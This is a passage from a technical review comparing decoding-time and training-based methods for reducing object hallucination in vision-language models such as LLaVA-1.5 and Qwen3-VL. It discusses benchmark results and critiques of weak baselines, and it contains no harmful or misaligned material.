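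Other work steers the model by shifting its internal vectors. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) shifts them only when attention to the image drops below a threshold, because low attention predicted hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions. Cheng and colleagues warn that attention doesn't reliably show what drives a decision, since the image's share of attention also rises when attention to the text merely weakens. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) chooses a different shift for each input and reports 20.2% less hallucination on CHAIR with LLaVA-1.5.

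Another option is to edit the weights once. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the model's internal vectors for faithful and hallucinated descriptions to extract the directions found only in the hallucinated ones. They then remove those directions from the weights most aligned with them. They report 23.4% less hallucination on older models, and the edited model runs as fast as before.

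### How VCD and OPERA compare with preference training

*RLAIF-V*, which trains a model with feedback on individual claims, compares its results with those of VCD and OPERA. All rows below are for LLaVA-1.5 7B. HA-DPO and POVID are preference-training methods that construct their preference pairs by rule.

| Method | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Answers with any hallucination (human raters) | Overall win rate against GPT-4V |
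|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 54.5% | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| VCD | 48.8% | 67.1% | 16.7% |
| OPERA | 45.1% | 63.0% | 13.1% |
| POVID | 48.1% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| HA-DPO | 39.9% | 53.4% | 17.2% |
| RLAIF-V | 10.5% | 44.5% | 22.5% |

The difference between 10.5% and 45.1% is too large to be a quirk of the benchmark, and the human raters also preferred RLAIF-V to either decoding method. But RLAIF-V also had training data and a much larger labeller, while VCD and OPERA had only the model itself. Some of RLAIF-V's lead also comes from naming fewer objects, as Lee found.

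POVID beat OPERA on only the last of the three measures, by half a point. Changing the weights evidently isn't enough to beat a decoding method. The quality of the feedback seems to account for much of RLAIF-V's advantage.

### Does the subtraction do anything?

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that VCD's gains on POPE have little to do with reducing hallucination. Noise makes objects hard to detect, so when they gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the noisy copies alone, it answered yes to only 28% of the questions in POPE's random setting, where half the correct answers are yes. Subtracting these predictions pushes the model towards yes, whether or not the object is there.

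On the clear COCO photos, the model had answered yes too rarely (39% of the time), so VCD's push toward yes raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about another image collection, GQA, it already answered yes 54% of the time, and VCD lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues then tried answering yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close, a rule not meant to reduce hallucination. It scored 89.6% on the COCO questions, one point higher than VCD.

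These comparisons used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. When a model samples its answers, as in the original VCD experiments, the cut-off helps by itself. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether an image contains a cell phone and gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%. Sampling would still produce "yes" 8.8% of the time. The cut-off is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.1%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding.

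On GQA's adversarial questions, adding only the cut-off raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%. In the random setting, the cut-off accounted for less of the gain, raising accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while full VCD reached 86.6%. VCD did worse than greedy decoding on captions, where a bias towards yes doesn't help.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extend the critique by testing whether VCD pushes LLaVA-1.5's wrong "yes" answers on POPE towards "no" more strongly than its right ones. When they ranked the answers by the strength of this push, a randomly chosen wrong answer ranked above a randomly chosen right one 52% of the time, about as often as by chance. VCD made the model more confident in 96.5% of its wrong "yes" answers.

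They also tested two variants, which did better. ICD, which adds a misleading instruction instead of noise, reached 64%, and SID, which reruns the model with only the image tokens it had ranked least important, reached 69%. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the signal as too weak because it explains under 3% of the variation in the push. That figure is low partly because only 7% of the yes answers were wrong, so even a fairly useful signal would explain little of the variation. Still, adding one constant to every question's score beat all three methods on POPE.

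The table shows their results for captions, as the share with an invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Replacing VCD's subtraction with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4% on LLaVA-1.5, better than VCD itself. For these models, switching from sampling to greedy decoding worked better than contrastive decoding and required no extra computation.

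The same control matters for methods that work differently. Cheng and colleagues describe their default as greedy decoding, but their untreated LLaVA-1.5 gets only 79.0% on adversarial POPE questions. With greedy decoding, Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% and Guo and colleagues 85.1%. CRG's 84.4% falls between these two scores, so much of its gain of more than five points on this test may come from a weak baseline. Its caption result is more reliable, because the untreated model's 52.8% is close to the 50% that others got with greedy decoding.

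### Results on current models

Guo and colleagues tested several training-free methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using greedy decoding throughout. PAI strengthens attention to the image, and DAMO smooths the changes from layer to layer.

| Method | POPE, adversarial (F1) | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects mentioned | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 88.0 | 57.4% | 10.3% | 86.5 |
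| PAI | 87.9 | 55.4% | 9.8% | 85.7 |
| DAMO | 88.4 | 61.0% | 9.5% | 86.4 |
| FADE | 88.2 | 55.8% | 9.9% | 86.5 |
| VCD | 87.4 | 26.6% | 8.0% | 85.7 |

Most of these changes are tiny. VCD did cut the share of captions with an invented object by more than half, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%. Shorter captions or fewer objects per caption would produce this pattern, and the comparison doesn't include caption length or the share of real objects mentioned.

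The evidence for other recent models is mixed. On InternVL3-8B, 29.2% of captions contained an invented object under greedy decoding, and no other method lowered that rate. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VCD lowered the rate from 36.6% under greedy decoding to 32.4%, which contradicts Bendre's finding for the same model. The two teams' greedy baselines are 14 points apart, so they must have used different settings, and VCD may help under some of them.

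CRG has the largest reported gains on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.5% in POPE's random setting and from 82.8% to 87.0% in the adversarial one. But its adversarial F1 of 87.1 is barely above the 86.7 that Guo and colleagues got from the same model with greedy decoding.

Training also improved Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples from the RLHF-V data. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 5.9% to 2.9%, and coverage rose from 62.3% to 67.4%. This result is better than any in the table above because the model became more accurate while mentioning more, although the two teams used different benchmarks. Their MMHal-Bench figures are less trustworthy. The trained LLaVA-1.5 has an overall score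 of 3.78, but its scores in the eight equally sized categories average 3.10, and the two numbers should match.

### Testing the reasons for training

The most common argument for training is that it uses extra compute only once, whereas VCD runs the model twice for every token of every answer. In Cheng's measurements, VCD added 62 milliseconds per token, or about six seconds for a 100-token answer. If RLAIF-V's training used the same eight GPUs as its feedback stage, the whole process took about 430 GPU-hours, which is roughly the time VCD adds over 250,000 such answers. The method of Sarker and colleagues took 6.2 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 3,600 answers. These comparisons are rough because the GPUs differed and real services process many requests together, but a popular model would quickly exceed either number of answers.

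The argument is much weaker against newer methods. FADE added about three milliseconds per token, so RLAIF-V would break even after about five million answers. The weight edits of Zhu and colleagues add no time per token.

Training also doesn't require developers to know why a model hallucinates, as they need only examples of better and worse answers. Each training-free method depends on an assumption about the cause, and these assumptions conflict. FADE is built on the finding that attention is reliable and feed-forward layers cause hallucinations, while CRG corrects attention. VCD assumes that noise brings out hallucinations, but this failed on POPE, where noise mostly pushed the model toward answering "no".

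Experiments by Sarker and colleagues show that training can work without the right theory. They believe that hallucination comes partly from unstable image vectors, so their first stage trains the model to produce similar vectors for 100 partly masked copies of a photo. For LLaVA-1.5, this stage lowered the share of objects that were invented on AMBER only from 7.8% to 7.3%. The second stage, which includes ordinary imitation of the corrected answers, lowered it to 4.2%. But some training failures do need a diagnosis, as when DPO let Bunny ignore the images.

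Instruction tuning, PPO, DPO and GRPO all came to VLMs from text models, as did contrastive decoding, which began as a way of comparing a strong text model with a weak one. Training is more practical because developers already run the training stages, and adding image examples to an existing run takes less work than maintaining a separate decoding system.

A single training run can improve many behaviours. Alibaba's reinforcement learning for Qwen3-VL covers formatting, clock reading and repeated text as well as accuracy, and no known decoding adjustment covers all of these. Even for hallucination alone, FADE needs different settings for different tasks. Its best α was 0.6 for POPE's yes/no questions, 1.0 for captions and only 0.02 for the broader MME benchmark. A chatbot handles all these kinds of request, so it would have to guess which setting to use. In the RLAIF-V comparison, training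 raised the overall win rate against GPT-4V by six points, while OPERA lowered it by three. However, the benefits of training don't automatically extend to other tasks, and the same model scored slightly lower on CV-Bench.

Finally, feedback from models makes it easier to extend training to new images and tasks. RLAIF-V needed no human labels, but its results depended heavily on which model did the labelling. In one experiment, replacing the 34-billion-parameter labeller with the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM raised the share of descriptions with an invented object from 20.6% to 33.0%. Feedback from models can also be biased, as with the judges that preferred confident detail to accuracy.

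The most convincing of these reasons seem to be that training has broad effects and that developers already do it. The extra computation is a good argument against VCD and OPERA but a poor one against training-free methods in general.

### The case for leaving the model alone

Leng and colleagues presented VCD as a response to the human effort and computation that fine-tuning and RLHF require. Zhu and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on accurate data is the most direct solution but consider it too expensive. This is a serious objection for a university group or a small company, which may be able to run a model with 8 billion parameters but have no preference data or labeller. Sarker and colleagues needed 6.2 GPU-hours, which suggests that training can require modest computation, although they relied on corrections that other people had already written.

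Advocates of training-free methods also point out that training can damage other abilities. Sarker and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 with CHiP, a variant of DPO, on the same 2,000 examples. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 8.3% to 3.9%, but coverage also fell, from 61.0% to 55.4%, and the F1 score on questions about relations dropped from 69.6 to 62.0. Developers can undo a decoding method by switching it off, but if they find such damage after training, they have to retrain or return to an earlier version.

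But training-free methods cause the same kind of damage while they are in use. Zhu and colleagues found that earlier methods of editing internal vectors made models repeat themselves and lose coherence. In Guo's tests on LLaVA-1.5, a steering method called VISTA cut the share of captions with an invented object from 49.8% to 19.2%, but it also cut the share of real objects mentioned from 80.6% to 62.6%.

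The third objection is that training requires access to the weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can run DPO on GPT-6.2 Astra, but most of the methods above don't help its users either. VCD needs the scores for all plausible tokens. CRG needs internal vectors and gradients, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out closed models. In Huang's comparison, the methods that work through an ordinary text interface are those that supply extra evidence, check a finished draft or decide whether to answer. Some training-free methods also need example data for calibration, as in 12 of the 44 core studies in the review.

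### Using both

The two approaches can work together. When the RLAIF-V version of LLaVA-1.5 generated 32 answers and kept the one with the highest DPO reward, the share of its descriptions with an invented object fell from 10.5% to 6.8%, and the share of its answers in which human raters found hallucinations fell from 44.5% to 39.7%. Generating 32 answers takes far more compute than VCD, so this makes sense mainly where errors have serious consequences.

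Any test of these methods on Qwen3-VL also combines them with training, because Alibaba has already trained the model with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The small gains in Guo's table may mean that this training had removed most of the errors the methods can correct. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that crude changes disrupt the finely tuned internal workings of stronger models.

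Ideas also move from decoding into training. mDPO's image pairs resemble VCD's comparison of the photo with a noisy copy, but mDPO needs the second image only during training. Similarly, VTI steers a model's internal vectors for each new image to make them more stable, while Sarker and colleagues trained for that stability directly, so the finished model needs no correction when it answers.
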